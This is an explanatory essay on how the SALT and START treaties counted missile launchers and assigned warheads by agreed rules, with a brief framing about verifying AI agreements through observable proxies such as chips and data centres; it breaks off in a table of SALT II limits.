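# How SALT and START counted launchers and attributed warheads, and what this suggests for verifying AI agreements by proxy

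## Missiles, warheads and what satellites could see

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START). These weapons were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and heavy bombers. SALT opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced its first agreements in May 1972. The last treaty in the series, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

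In 1972 each government worried about the other's warheads but had no way to count them, so their negotiators limited objects that each side could see from outside. A proxy is an observable thing that is counted in place of something that matters but that nobody can observe. A counting rule sets what an observed object counts as under a treaty, whatever it contains. For instance, a missile silo can count as one launcher whether or not it holds a missile.

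Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. An AI system's capabilities matter most but are hard to observe, while the chips that run it and the buildings that house them are easier to see.

### From warhead to launcher

The warhead is the nuclear explosive. It sits inside a reentry vehicle (RV), a cone that protects it from the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. The RV sits on top of a missile, usually under a nose cover, and the missile stands in a launcher, which can be an underground silo, a tube in a submarine, or a vehicle for mobile missiles. Each layer conceals the one inside it, so an observer outside the country normally sees only the launcher.

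The 1972 agreements refer to "national technical means" of verification (NTM), a deliberately vague name for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that the two parties agreed to verify compliance with this equipment rather than on-site inspections, and not to interfere with each other's equipment.

Before the talks began, American officials had written down what they could and could not check. Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, sent the White House the findings of a study by the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and other agencies (Smith, 1969, *NSSM-28 Report*). The agencies thought Moscow would very probably refuse any inspection on its territory, and they warned that a long, fruitless campaign for inspection would delay an agreement that the United States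 might want quickly. The treaty would therefore have to limit things that American equipment could watch from a distance.

### Photographing launchers

Satellites were good at finding silos. By 1961, according to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, they could photograph large areas of the Soviet Union sharply enough to reveal silos. By June 1964 Corona, the first American series of photographic satellites, had covered all 25 missile complexes then in existence, according to a history of the American space programme quoted in lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

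Silos suit satellite observation because they take a long time to build and can't be moved afterwards. A crew digs a shaft tens of metres deep, lines it with concrete and steel, fits a door heavy enough to survive a nearby explosion, and connects the site to roads, power and a control centre. Satellites pass over many times during this work, so a week of cloud only delays the count. Soviet crews also built silos in groups of six for the large SS-9 missile and groups of ten for the SS-11 and SS-13, so an analyst who had found part of a group had a good idea of how many more to look for.

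The precision of the American figures shows how well this worked. For 1 July 1969, Smith gives the Soviet Union 1,046 to 1,056 operational ICBM launchers, an uncertainty of about one per cent. The estimate for launchers under construction was less precise, at 228 to 290. The agencies were also highly confident in their counts of submarines and launch tubes. Submarines are hidden at sea, but satellites could see them during their long construction in shipyards and when they returned to port.

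Satellites could not see through a closed silo door, and the agencies conceded that they could not be confident of noticing if the Soviet Union put ICBMs into 135 silos built for shorter-range missiles. They also could not easily tell whether a new silo was deep enough for a larger missile, or whether an abandoned one was unusable unless its owner had blown it up and left a crater. Mobile launchers were even harder to monitor. The United States would be sure of detecting mobile ICBMs only once 100 to 300 were deployed, and even then could estimate only roughly how many there were. The study therefore found a complete ban on mobile missiles easier to check than a numerical limit, because under a ban seeing even one would be evidence of a violation.

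Missiles were hard to count because they can be moved and kept inside buildings, and a factory conceals how many it makes. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), an analysis for the US Congress, notes that outsiders can detect raw materials arriving at a plant and shifts changing, but cannot identify the product until it leaves the building, unless they have someone inside. The 1969 study proposed limiting launchers but not missiles, both because missiles were hard to count and because a country's strategic strength depends more on how many launchers it has. A spare missile is of little use in the first hours of a war if there is nothing to fire it from. This argument is sound except that a silo might be reloaded after the first shot.

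### Watching missile tests

Radars and listening posts supplied a different kind of evidence, but only when a missile flew. Time's *Would the U.S. be able to detect it?* describes the test of a Soviet SS-18, a heavy ICBM with ten warheads, from the range at Tyuratam towards the western Pacific, some 5,000 miles away. The heat of the launch triggers infrared sensors on a satellite 22,000 miles up. Within seconds, computer-run equipment on land, aircraft and ships locks onto the missile and tracks it. Radar can pick out each reentry vehicle once the missile releases it. Listening posts record telemetry, the performance data that the missile radios to the ground.

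A state can hardly develop a dependable missile without tests that others can observe. Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 1979 that a new system needs 20 to 30 tests before anyone can rely on it, and that the United States could monitor enough of them for its purposes (cited in Lowenthal). Observers therefore knew a good deal about what a *type* of missile could do, but not what any particular missile in its silo carried.

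### How MIRVs broke the link between launcher and warhead

This gap was tolerable through most of the 1960s because one launcher meant roughly one warhead. Smith counts 1,065 independently targetable warheads on American ICBMs in mid-1969, a figure that includes a few research launchers, against 1,054 operational launchers. Some missiles already carried several warheads, such as the American Polaris A-3 with three, but these fell in a cluster on a single target, and the study counted each cluster as one warhead.

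Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) meant that counting launchers no longer gave the number of warheads, because one launcher could now threaten three targets, or ten. A missile with MIRVs carries its reentry vehicles on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus points itself at the first target and releases a reentry vehicle. It then adjusts its course with small thrusters, releases another towards a second target, and repeats this until it is empty.

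Satellites could see very little of this. The United States planned to replace about 510 of its older Minuteman missiles with the Minuteman III, which could carry three MIRVs and fit in the existing silos after some changes to their interiors. Fully loaded, the new missiles would add about a thousand warheads to the American force, but satellite photographs would show the same 1,054 launchers before and after.

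The agencies set out how much of the MIRV programme on the other side they would be able to see:

- They had high confidence of detecting MIRV tests on Soviet ICBMs, at least a year before the weapon became operational.
- For SLBMs the chance of detecting such tests was only about even.
- Once testing was over, they had little or no confidence of telling how many missiles carried MIRVs.

A minority disputed even the first of these, arguing that a state might develop MIRVs without tests, or without recognisable tests, if it accepted more expense and less certainty that the weapon would work. The majority thought this implausible, and past Soviet practice supported their view. Everyone agreed about the last item on the list, which meant that an outside observer could detect MIRVs during testing but had almost no chance afterwards. Timing therefore mattered, and by 1 June 1969 the United States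 had already completed 14 of 52 planned test flights.

Thirteen years later, little had changed. Lowenthal writes that physical inspection is the only sure way to learn how many warheads are on a missile in its launcher, and that a single inspection would not be enough, because the owner could add more warheads the next day. The treaties dealt with this problem in different ways.

| Agreement | Status | What it counted | How it treated warheads on missiles |
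|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | In force from October 1972, for five years | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs; modern missile submarines | Did not count them |
| SALT II (1979) | Never ratified | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs; heavy bombers; lower ceilings on launchers of MIRVed missiles | Set no overall total, but capped the number per missile |
| START I (1991) | In force 1994–2009 | Deployed missiles and their launchers; heavy bombers; warheads | Gave each missile type an agreed number, whatever a given missile carried |
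| START II (1993) | Never took effect | Warheads, with a ban on MIRVs on ICBMs | Kept agreed numbers by type, with wider scope to lower them |
| New START (2010) | In force February 2011 to February 2026 | Deployed missiles and bombers; launchers; warheads | Counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile |

### Monitoring, verification and the word "adequate"

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting data about what the other side is doing. Verification means assessing those data and deciding how significant they are and what response they call for. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), also written for Congress, breaks the process into steps: monitor the forces that the treaty limits, judge whether they comply with its terms or are ambiguous, and decide what to do about an ambiguity or a confirmed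 violation.

A case from the 1969 study shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose a treaty lets each side replace old launchers with new ones, and a satellite photographs a new group of silos. The monitoring has worked, but the photograph doesn't show whether the silos are a lawful replacement or an illegal addition. To determine that, someone has to establish whether an equal number of old launchers has gone out of service, and the treaty has to define "out of service". Agreed procedures for destroying a silo in plain view help more here than better cameras.

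Specialists asked whether verification was adequate, and graded their confidence on a scale from high to very low. According to Lowenthal, they avoided calling an agreement "verifiable" because the word implied a certainty that no one could attain.

The case for calling verification "adequate" depended on how large a violation would have to be to matter. The agencies admitted in 1969 that the Soviet Union could make small additions to its forces without detection. They reasoned that it would run the political risk of cheating only to shift the strategic balance, which would take a programme too large to hide. Their calculations gave this argument some support. In one set, which assumed a ban on MIRVs and only 200 anti-missile interceptors on each side, 500 extra Soviet ICBMs of modest accuracy made no difference to the damage the United States could do in retaliation. The agencies expected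 to detect a deployment of mobile missiles before it reached that size, at 100 to 300 missiles. With 700 extra ICBMs of high accuracy, the share of the Soviet population that American retaliation could kill fell from 33 to 29 per cent.

These results depended heavily on the other terms of the agreement. When the Soviet Union had 1,500 interceptors instead of 200, the same 700 missiles brought the figure below 10 per cent. The same monitoring equipment was therefore adequate with 200 interceptors but arguably not with 1,500. Whether monitoring is adequate depends on the whole agreement, including the forces it leaves in place, as well as on how well the satellites perform.

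By the same reasoning, the verification standard must become stricter as arsenals shrink. Lowenthal argues that under the cuts President Reagan proposed in 1982, a smaller hidden stock would be enough to upset the balance because each side would have fewer weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* recounts that the Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection.

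## Counting launchers under SALT I, and what the count missed

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defended areas with 100 interceptor missiles in each. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missile launchers and submarines, but not warheads, for five years while negotiations continued.

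### What the agreement froze

Article I of *SALT I* barred both sides from starting construction of additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under active construction. The article gives no number, so each side's limit was whatever it had built or begun. The State Department (1972) put this at 1,054 launchers for the United States and "about 1,618" for the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure was an American intelligence estimate.

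Satellite photographs would have revealed a breach of Article I as new silo construction. Limits on test and training launchers were harder to police. The parties agreed only that there would be "no significant increase" in their number, and a state could build training launchers at its operational bases, so a new silo photographed in a missile field might be a violation or a training site. The freeze did not cover mobile launchers, which were the hardest to monitor by satellite. The United States had wanted to ban them but dropped the demand to get the agreement signed. It announced instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

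Article II dealt with missile size, because a bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads. It barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy missiles. The Soviet SS-9 was the only modern heavy missile then in service. An agreed statement added that neither side would significantly increase the dimensions of its silos, which the two chief negotiators took to mean by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Silo size thus served as a proxy for missile size. Satellites could detect a crew tearing out a silo's lining and digging a wider shaft, though they would not detect a heavy missile being loaded into a light silo.

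This proxy was loose. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 per cent wider increases its volume by 32 per cent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and making it 15 per cent deeper as well brings the increase to 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The text refers to "dimensions" without specifying whether one or both could grow, and depth is difficult to measure from above. A new missile might also fit its silo more tightly than the old one. The two sides also disagreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced that it would treat any ICBM significantly larger in volume than the biggest existing light one, the Soviet SS-11, as heavy. The Soviet delegation refused to adopt a common definition, and the two sides argued over the question when the Soviet Union began putting larger missiles into SS-11 silos.

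The submarine limits did come with numbers, in a protocol:

| | Tubes before any replacement | Maximum tubes | Maximum modern missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 44 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 62 |

To go from the first column to the second, a state had to give up one older launcher for each new tube. The United States was allowed 54 extra tubes, matching its 54 old Titan II missiles. A state had to start dismantling the old launchers by the day the replacement submarine began its sea trials, and satellites could see both events. If a submarine with the 741st Soviet tube had put to sea before the Soviets began dismantling old silos or submarines, the United States would have had evidence of a violation. A 63rd modern submarine in a shipyard or port would also have been evidence.

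The exchange worked much as the negotiators intended. By November 1978 the Soviet Union had its full 950 tubes, while its ICBM launchers had fallen from about 1,618 to 1,398. The combined total was 2,348, within ten of the 1972 figure.

### Why the agreement left MIRVs out

Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. The State Department explained in its letter that the United States could therefore go on converting silos for Minuteman III and submarine tubes for Poseidon, both of which carried MIRVs.

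American officials had argued for three years about whether to ban MIRVs. The main justification for MIRVs was that they could overwhelm missile defences, since a defender would run out of interceptors. If both sides gave up defences, the case for MIRVs would weaken. In 1969 Gerard Smith of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who also led the American delegation, proposed to "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen the number of launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and missile defences. He warned that by leaving some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history of the episode based on American government records, takes its title from this remark.

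Smith's agency also warned that MIRVs would eventually favour the Soviet Union, whose missiles were larger. It predicted in June 1969 that Soviet ICBMs could carry up to eight MIRVs each by 1978. With eight each, 400 SS-9s could launch 3,200 accurate warheads at the American Minuteman silos. The forecast was close, although newer types of missile carried the warheads. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet archives to show that by 1978–79 the Soviet Union had almost 500 ICBMs with multiple warheads, with more than 3,000 warheads in total.

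Supporters of a ban wanted to stop flight tests, the one stage at which outsiders could detect MIRVs. A panel with members from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Smith's agency worked out what a test ban would have to cover. As Perez, in *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*, reported to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, it would have to prohibit tests of:

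- all multiple reentry vehicles, including the older kind that fell in a cluster;
- manoeuvring reentry vehicles and the bus that releases them;
- any mechanism for dispensing several reentry vehicles;
- decoys and other aids for getting through defences within the atmosphere.

Several other measures would make monitoring easier but are not essential. The two sides could agree to test only at known ranges and at times announced in advance, and to keep transmitting telemetry. They could also ban space launches that put several satellites into orbit, because a device that releases satellites one by one works much like a MIRV bus.

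The Joint Chiefs opposed a moratorium on testing because it would mean trusting "an unpredictable adversary", and they insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. Pentagon planners also doubted that the United States could reliably monitor Soviet missile defences, and wanted MIRVs as insurance against them. But several of Kissinger's scientific advisers and an advisory committee led by John McCloy, a former senior official, believed that American intelligence could monitor bans on both MIRVs and missile defences without inspectors.

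Much of this disagreement was about timing. MIRVs were almost undetectable after testing, so a test ban could work without inspectors only if it took effect before either side had finished testing. Because the United States was ahead, each of its test flights made a ban harder to negotiate. Perez pointed out that Moscow might already find it hard to believe that the United States had not developed a MIRV accurate enough to destroy silos.

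In April 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other would not accept. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, but to allow production. It was about to finish its own tests, so it could have kept producing a proven weapon while the Soviet Union could not test one. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment, without inspection, but to allow testing. That would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and satellites could not have checked compliance with the bans. Once the United States completed its tests that summer, the Soviet Union was no longer interested in a ban on tests alone.

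Kieninger argues that the White House included inspection because it expected a refusal, and wanted to satisfy Congress without giving up MIRVs. The records he cites support this. Nixon called MIRVs the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line", and he forbade Smith to present the "stop where we are" plan to the Soviet delegation. But Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows how the Soviet leaders would have responded to Smith's plan, so the records don't prove that the White House passed up a ban Moscow would have signed.

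The lead in MIRVs also let Washington accept fewer launchers than Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper, presented the agreement as interrupting Soviet programmes while leaving MIRVs alone. The Defense Department's official history likewise attributes the unequal ceilings to American technology. This argument was difficult to make in public because the launcher totals were simple to compare and showed the United States behind. Marshall Wright, an official who handled relations with Congress, predicted that it would fail with all but the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans.

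### 1,054 launchers, 2,154 warheads

The Minuteman III programme shows how far warheads could grow under the freeze. The first of these missiles went on alert in August 1970, and by July 1975 the United States had 550 of them, each with up to three warheads. It also had 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titan IIs with one warhead each. If every Minuteman III carried three, the total was:

550 × 3 + 504 = 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers.

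If *n* of a force's *L* launchers hold missiles with *k* warheads each, and the rest hold single-warhead missiles, the force carries *L* + *n*(*k* − 1) warheads. The Interim Agreement fixed *L* at 1,054 for American ICBMs but did not limit *n* or *k*, and the *n*(*k* − 1) term added 1,100 warheads.

Even this figure needs a small correction. Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987* counts 2,144 warheads, because ten of the Minuteman IIs carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders during a war instead of warheads. A satellite could not have distinguished these ten from the other Minuteman IIs while they were in their silos.

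The growth at sea was much larger. The United States had 656 submarine tubes in both 1970 and 1978, but Norris and colleagues show the warheads in them rising from 656 to 5,120. By 1978, 496 of the tubes held missiles with MIRVs, so 5,120 works out to ten warheads on each of those missiles and one on each of the other 160. For ICBMs and SLBMs together, US warheads rose from 1,700 in 1969 to 7,264 in 1978, while the number of launchers stayed at 1,710.

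The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs with MIRVs in 1974. Norris and colleagues estimate that its ICBM warheads rose from 1,547 at the end of 1972 to 5,002 at the end of 1980, while the number of ICBM launchers fell. Totals for all strategic weapons, including those on bombers, depend on who is counting:

| Date and source | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1972, Pentagon | 5,700 | 2,500 |
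| End of 1972, Norris and colleagues | 7,601 | 2,573 |
| 1 January 1980, Pentagon | 9,200 | 6,000 |
| End of 1980, Norris and colleagues | 10,608 | 7,480 |

Bombers account for much of the gap between the American figures, because Norris and colleagues assigned them more weapons than the Pentagon did in its public reports. A later edition, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), changed the Soviet totals only slightly, to 2,550 and 7,488. The Soviet totals are uncertain because American intelligence did not know how many warheads each Soviet missile carried. The researchers used either the most a missile could carry or the number a treaty assigned to it, though they thought it unlikely that every missile had a full load.

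### Spare missiles and reloading

A launcher count also does not limit missiles kept outside launchers. The American agencies had accepted this in 1969 because a spare missile still needs a launcher, but new Soviet missiles weakened that argument. The SS-17 and SS-18 used a "cold launch," in which gas pushed the missile out of the silo before its main engine ignited, so the exhaust did much less damage to the silo. In December 1978 a panel of the House Armed Services Committee warned that crews could reload such silos within hours.

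The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the launcher as its basic unit and tried to close this gap with restrictions on handling missiles. In Article IV, paragraph 5, of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side undertook:

- not to supply ICBM deployment areas with more missiles than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement;
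- not to store missiles beyond normal deployment requirements at launch sites, or build storage for them there;
- not to develop, test or deploy systems for rapidly reloading ICBM launchers.

An agreed statement defined normal deployment as one missile per launcher. These rules focused on what satellites could watch. Photographs might show extra missiles beside a silo or a crew practising with reloading equipment, but probably not missiles in a distant depot. The rules set no limit on how many missiles a country could keep there.

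In October 1980 Robin Beard, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, disclosed that Soviet crews had recently practised reloading 25 to 40 SS-18 silos over five days. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980), most American analysts thought this violated the intent of SALT II, but it was unclear whether it broke the letter of the treaty. The treaty's rule on reloading did not define "rapid". The informal American view was that it meant under 24 hours, but Beard did not say how long each silo took.

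Beard released the information a month before a presidential election, to show that SALT II was full of loopholes. He went well beyond the exercise by arguing that if crews could reload forty silos, they could reload every SS-18 silo. They would have to do so during a nuclear war, at sites the United States knew about and might already have attacked. Norris and Cochran accept that the Soviet military practised reloading and had some ability to do it, but think it unlikely to have worked in such a war. They add that the United States may have had its own plans to reload submarines from supply ships at sea. Spare missiles were a gap in the count, but mattered far less than MIRVs, whose extra warheads were ready to fire from the start.

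### Whether the freeze pushed competition into warheads

McCloy warned Nixon in May 1971 that ceilings on launchers alone would open a new competition in MIRVs. Kieninger goes further and concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race". The dates of the American and Soviet programmes show that the freeze was not the original cause of the rise in warheads after 1972, though that rise seems to support Kieninger's conclusion. President Johnson authorised the American MIRV programme in 1965, and test flights began in 1968. Podvig's archival records date the start of work on the Soviet SS-18 to 1969, and on the SS-17 and SS-19 to 1970. Some American analysts argued that Soviet work began even earlier, with an SS-9 variant that released three reentry vehicles without a bus. This claim is weaker because it depends on counting the design as a primitive MIRV, when others classed it as a simple cluster.

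The United States had also stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, five years before any treaty required it to, and was putting more warheads on its existing missiles because that was cheaper. It would very probably have built the Minuteman III without the Interim Agreement. The better criticism is that the negotiators knew about this growth in warheads and did not limit it, although this was their last chance to agree on a ban they could monitor without inspectors.

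The freeze prevented some growth in launchers, but it is hard to know how much. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year during the talks. At that pace it would have added a thousand in five years, many of which could later have carried MIRVs. But Norris and colleagues estimate that the number of Soviet ICBM launchers grew by 308 in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, which suggests that the build-up was already slowing. Soviet planners were by then turning to better-protected silos and missiles with several warheads, so the agreement may have confirmed a decision they were already making.

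It also made launcher numbers predictable. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 ICBM launchers in 1979, and Podvig found the same number for 1980 in the Soviet archives. Forecasts of warheads were much less accurate. Podvig cites American intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, but Norris and colleagues estimate there were 6,420 in 1986.

The United States tried to limit Soviet MIRVs once its own lead began to shrink. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on its land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed, a position he privately described as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". Brezhnev rejected the proposal, and Soviet tests began that summer. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have up to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs,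 within a total of 2,400. To enforce the 1,320 limit, the two sides needed a way to decide which launchers held MIRVs without looking inside them.

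## The SALT II rule that one multiple-warhead test counts for the whole type

By January 1975 the Soviet Union had three types of ICBM with MIRVs in service or close to it: the SS-17, the SS-18 and the SS-19. The SS-18 was the hardest to count. Soviet engineers had tested one version with MIRVs and another with a single warhead. Both fitted the same silo and looked identical from above once the silo door was closed, so the United States could not have checked a Soviet claim that half the SS-18s carried one warhead each.

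Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, explained the possible solutions to President Ford on 29 January, two days before the SALT talks resumed in Geneva. Kissinger was then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, and he chaired the Verification Panel. The panel brought together senior officials from the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to the Defense Department's *SALT II*. It had listed many possible counting rules and ranked them by how much the United States needed each one.

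It did not believe that any set of rules, however elaborate, would cover every problem that might arise by the mid-1980s. It advised the delegation to begin by describing the problems and asking the Soviet side for solutions. If the Soviets objected to an American rule, they would have to offer another that worked.

### Rules for missiles, silos and submarines

Under SALT II, if a state had flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs even once, every deployed missile of that type would count as MIRVed, including any that carried a single warhead. Radars and listening posts could supply evidence of the test.

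Flight-test data would show which missile types had MIRVs, but not how many missiles of each type were in silos. To count them, the panel relied on construction work at the silos. All three new Soviet missiles needed changes to existing silos, and American analysts believed they could recognise these changes in satellite photographs. Under the second rule, any silo with these changes would count as MIRVed, so the number would come from counting those silos in the photographs.

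Submarines were harder, because the Soviet navy might put MIRVs on them without any visible change. The panel expected Soviet engineers to develop a MIRVed missile that would fit the existing tubes of the Delta class. It proposed that once any submarine of a class carried MIRVs, every tube in the class should count, which meant 420 tubes for the Delta class. The panel was willing to phase them in at about 200 a year, since the Soviet navy could not re-equip them all at once.

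Kissinger doubted that Moscow wanted 420 MIRVed SLBMs. Brezhnev had told him that Soviet submarine missiles were not very good, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one with MIRVs. Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger expected to settle for counting only a longer version of the submarine, then in development, although Kissinger admitted he did not know how to tell the two versions apart. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried that the rule would also catch old American submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Schlesinger replied that Polaris used a smaller tube than its MIRVed successor, Poseidon, and that Soviet analysts could see the difference.

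Another rule covered launchers that stopped holding MIRVs. Near the end of a ten-year treaty, for example, the Soviet Union might want to remove MIRVs from some silos to make room under the limit for MIRVs at sea. A satellite could not confirm that the missile now in the silo had only one warhead. The panel therefore proposed that a launcher, once counted as MIRVed, would always count unless its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or converted it by procedures both sides had agreed on. According to Kissinger's briefing paper, there seemed to be no way to remove a silo from the count short of dismantling or destroying it. Schlesinger objected because the United States might also want to move MIRVs from Minuteman III silos to submarines and keep the silos. He wanted the delegation to stress agreed procedures and say less about destruction.

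Most of the remaining proposals had the same problem, because a rule that caught Soviet cheating also restricted something the United States planned to do. Soviet crews might deepen an SS-11 silo to protect it better against a nearby explosion, but a few extra feet could also make room for an SS-17. The panel considered banning all changes to silos without MIRVs, which would have removed the ambiguity but disrupted American work on Minuteman. It also considered counting every silo at a base where crews had changed their ground equipment or operating procedures, but Schlesinger pointed out that the United States might want to change its own equipment or procedures.

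The panel rejected several ideas outright. One was to count every launcher large enough for a new MIRVed missile. This would have dealt with a future Soviet missile designed to fit unmodified SS-11 silos, but any new American missile would also fit existing American silos. Kissinger joked that the rule would be fine if the delegation could get it applied to only one side. The panel also saw no need to count the older Soviet missiles whose several warheads fell in a cluster, because it thought Moscow was very unlikely to secretly convert them into true MIRVs.

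### Why one test and not five

American officials estimated that a state needed 15 to 20 flight tests to develop a MIRV system fully. One test does not give it a usable weapon, so a threshold of five tests looks fairer. Kissinger told Ford that he had at first thought the United States could permit more than one test, but the panel persuaded him otherwise with two arguments.

One assumption behind the rule was that a state has no reason to test a missile with MIRVs if it plans to deploy it without them. A threshold of one test therefore puts no burden on an honest state that knows the rule before it starts testing.

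The other argument for a threshold of one was that engineers could develop the bus, which releases the reentry vehicles, on flights that released only one warhead. Suppose the treaty allowed five MIRV tests. Engineers could fly the bus 20 times, releasing one warhead on 15 flights and several on the other five. Every flight would teach them about the bus's guidance and engines, and they would have a fully developed MIRV system after only five "MIRV tests". To prevent this, negotiators would have to define which single-warhead flights counted as MIRV tests. With a threshold of one, the whole type counts as MIRVed after the first release of two independently aimed reentry vehicles. A state could still fly the bus with one warhead every time, but it would then have to deploy a weapon whose full release sequence it had never tested.

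Ford asked whether a failed test would count, and Kissinger said that any MIRV test would. This was sensible because an outside observer can see what a missile released more easily than whether its designers considered the test a success. Kissinger was willing to concede a higher threshold if necessary, but no more than five tests.

The panel's first argument did not apply to the SS-18, since Soviet engineers had tested both the single-warhead and MIRVed versions before anyone had proposed a rule. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, believed that all the SS-18s deployed so far had single warheads. If he was right, the rule would count every one of them as MIRVed when none were. Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the problem might disappear if the Soviet Union replaced them with the MIRVed version before it reached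 the limit of 1,320. Kissinger thought this possible but insisted that for now every SS-18 had to count as MIRVed. He told Ford that even on-site inspection would not help much.

### The 150 extra silos at Malmstrom

One rule in the middle rank would have been stricter than the others. ICBM silos are grouped into complexes that share a support base, and if any launcher at a complex held MIRVs, all the launchers there would count as MIRVed. The panel feared that Soviet crews might slip MIRVed missiles into silos that officially held single-warhead ones, which would be hardest to notice where both kinds stood side by side. Duckett added that the CIA could often recognise a MIRV deployment from the buildings at its support base. This evidence identified a complex but not an individual silo, so the complex was a natural unit to count.

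The Air Force was about to create a mixed complex of its own. It planned to put 50 Minuteman IIIs at Malmstrom in Montana, where the other 150 silos would keep single-warhead Minuteman IIs. With 500 Minuteman IIIs at other fields, the United States would have 550 MIRVed ICBMs. Counted by complex, it would have 700:

500 + 200 = 700, an overcount of 150.

Kissinger warned that this would push the United States over the limit of 1,320 when its sixth Trident submarine entered service, in about 1981. American plans included 496 submarine tubes for Poseidon, and each Trident submarine has 24 tubes, so five Tridents bring the total to 700 + 496 + 120 = 1,316 and a sixth brings it to 1,340. If only the 550 actual Minuteman IIIs count, there is room for 11 Tridents. The overcount would have forced the United States to give up about six Tridents, or as many MIRVed missiles elsewhere as those submarines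 would carry.

The rule on silos could have been even worse for the United States. Minuteman II and Minuteman III silos looked the same from the outside, so Soviet negotiators could apply the American logic and count all 1,000. Kissinger expected them to protest and then accept 550, but to demand something in exchange. He told the meeting that the SS-18 posed the same problem.

The officials considered several options. Moving the 50 missiles to another field would cost half a billion dollars, Brown estimated. The Air Force could treat the part of Malmstrom with Minuteman IIIs as a separate complex, or let Soviet inspectors look into the remaining Minuteman II silos. William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, liked the idea of inspection. Ford, who had never heard the Pentagon offer Soviet visitors so much freedom, said, "That's certainly a change!" Kissinger and the chief negotiator,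 Alexis Johnson, were sure that the Soviets would refuse.

Schlesinger wanted to continue the deployment. He argued that a pause would reduce the pressure on Moscow to reach an agreement, and that Soviet officials had other sources of information about American missiles, including testimony to Congress. Ford nevertheless favoured a pause of about six weeks, which would do very little harm, to see whether the Soviet delegation raised the issue. The pause was short, since all 550 Minuteman IIIs were in place by July.

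### The rule in the treaty

The two sides took more than four years to turn these ideas into an agreed text. In November 1975 an American note attached to the Ford Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed MIRV verification among the unresolved issues. The finished rule is in Article II, paragraph 5, of the SALT II treaty and the statements attached to it. As FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets it out, the rule works in stages:

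1. A reentry vehicle is independently targetable if, after separation from the booster, a bus or its own steering sends it to a separate aim point on an unrelated trajectory. This definition leaves out clusters.
2. A missile type counts as MIRVed if its owner has flight-tested it with two or more such reentry vehicles, whether or not the owner has also tested it with one.
3. If a state has developed and tested a launcher for a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type count, apart from those used for tests and training.
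4. If any launcher contains or launches a MIRVed missile, the parties treat it as one developed and tested for that purpose.

Together, the last two provisions extended the penalty for cheating detected at one silo to every launcher of the same type. If American analysts caught a Soviet crew loading an SS-19 into a silo that officially held single-warhead missiles, that launcher and every other launcher of its type would count as MIRVed.

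To avoid arguments about past tests, the treaty names the types that counted at signature. The American types were the Minuteman III, Poseidon and first Trident missile, and the Soviet types were the SS-17, SS-18, SS-19 and submarine-launched SS-N-18. The treaty lists the Soviet missiles under their Soviet designations.

Article V contains the limits that depended on this rule. Each limit fits inside the next:

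| What counts | Limit | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 576 |
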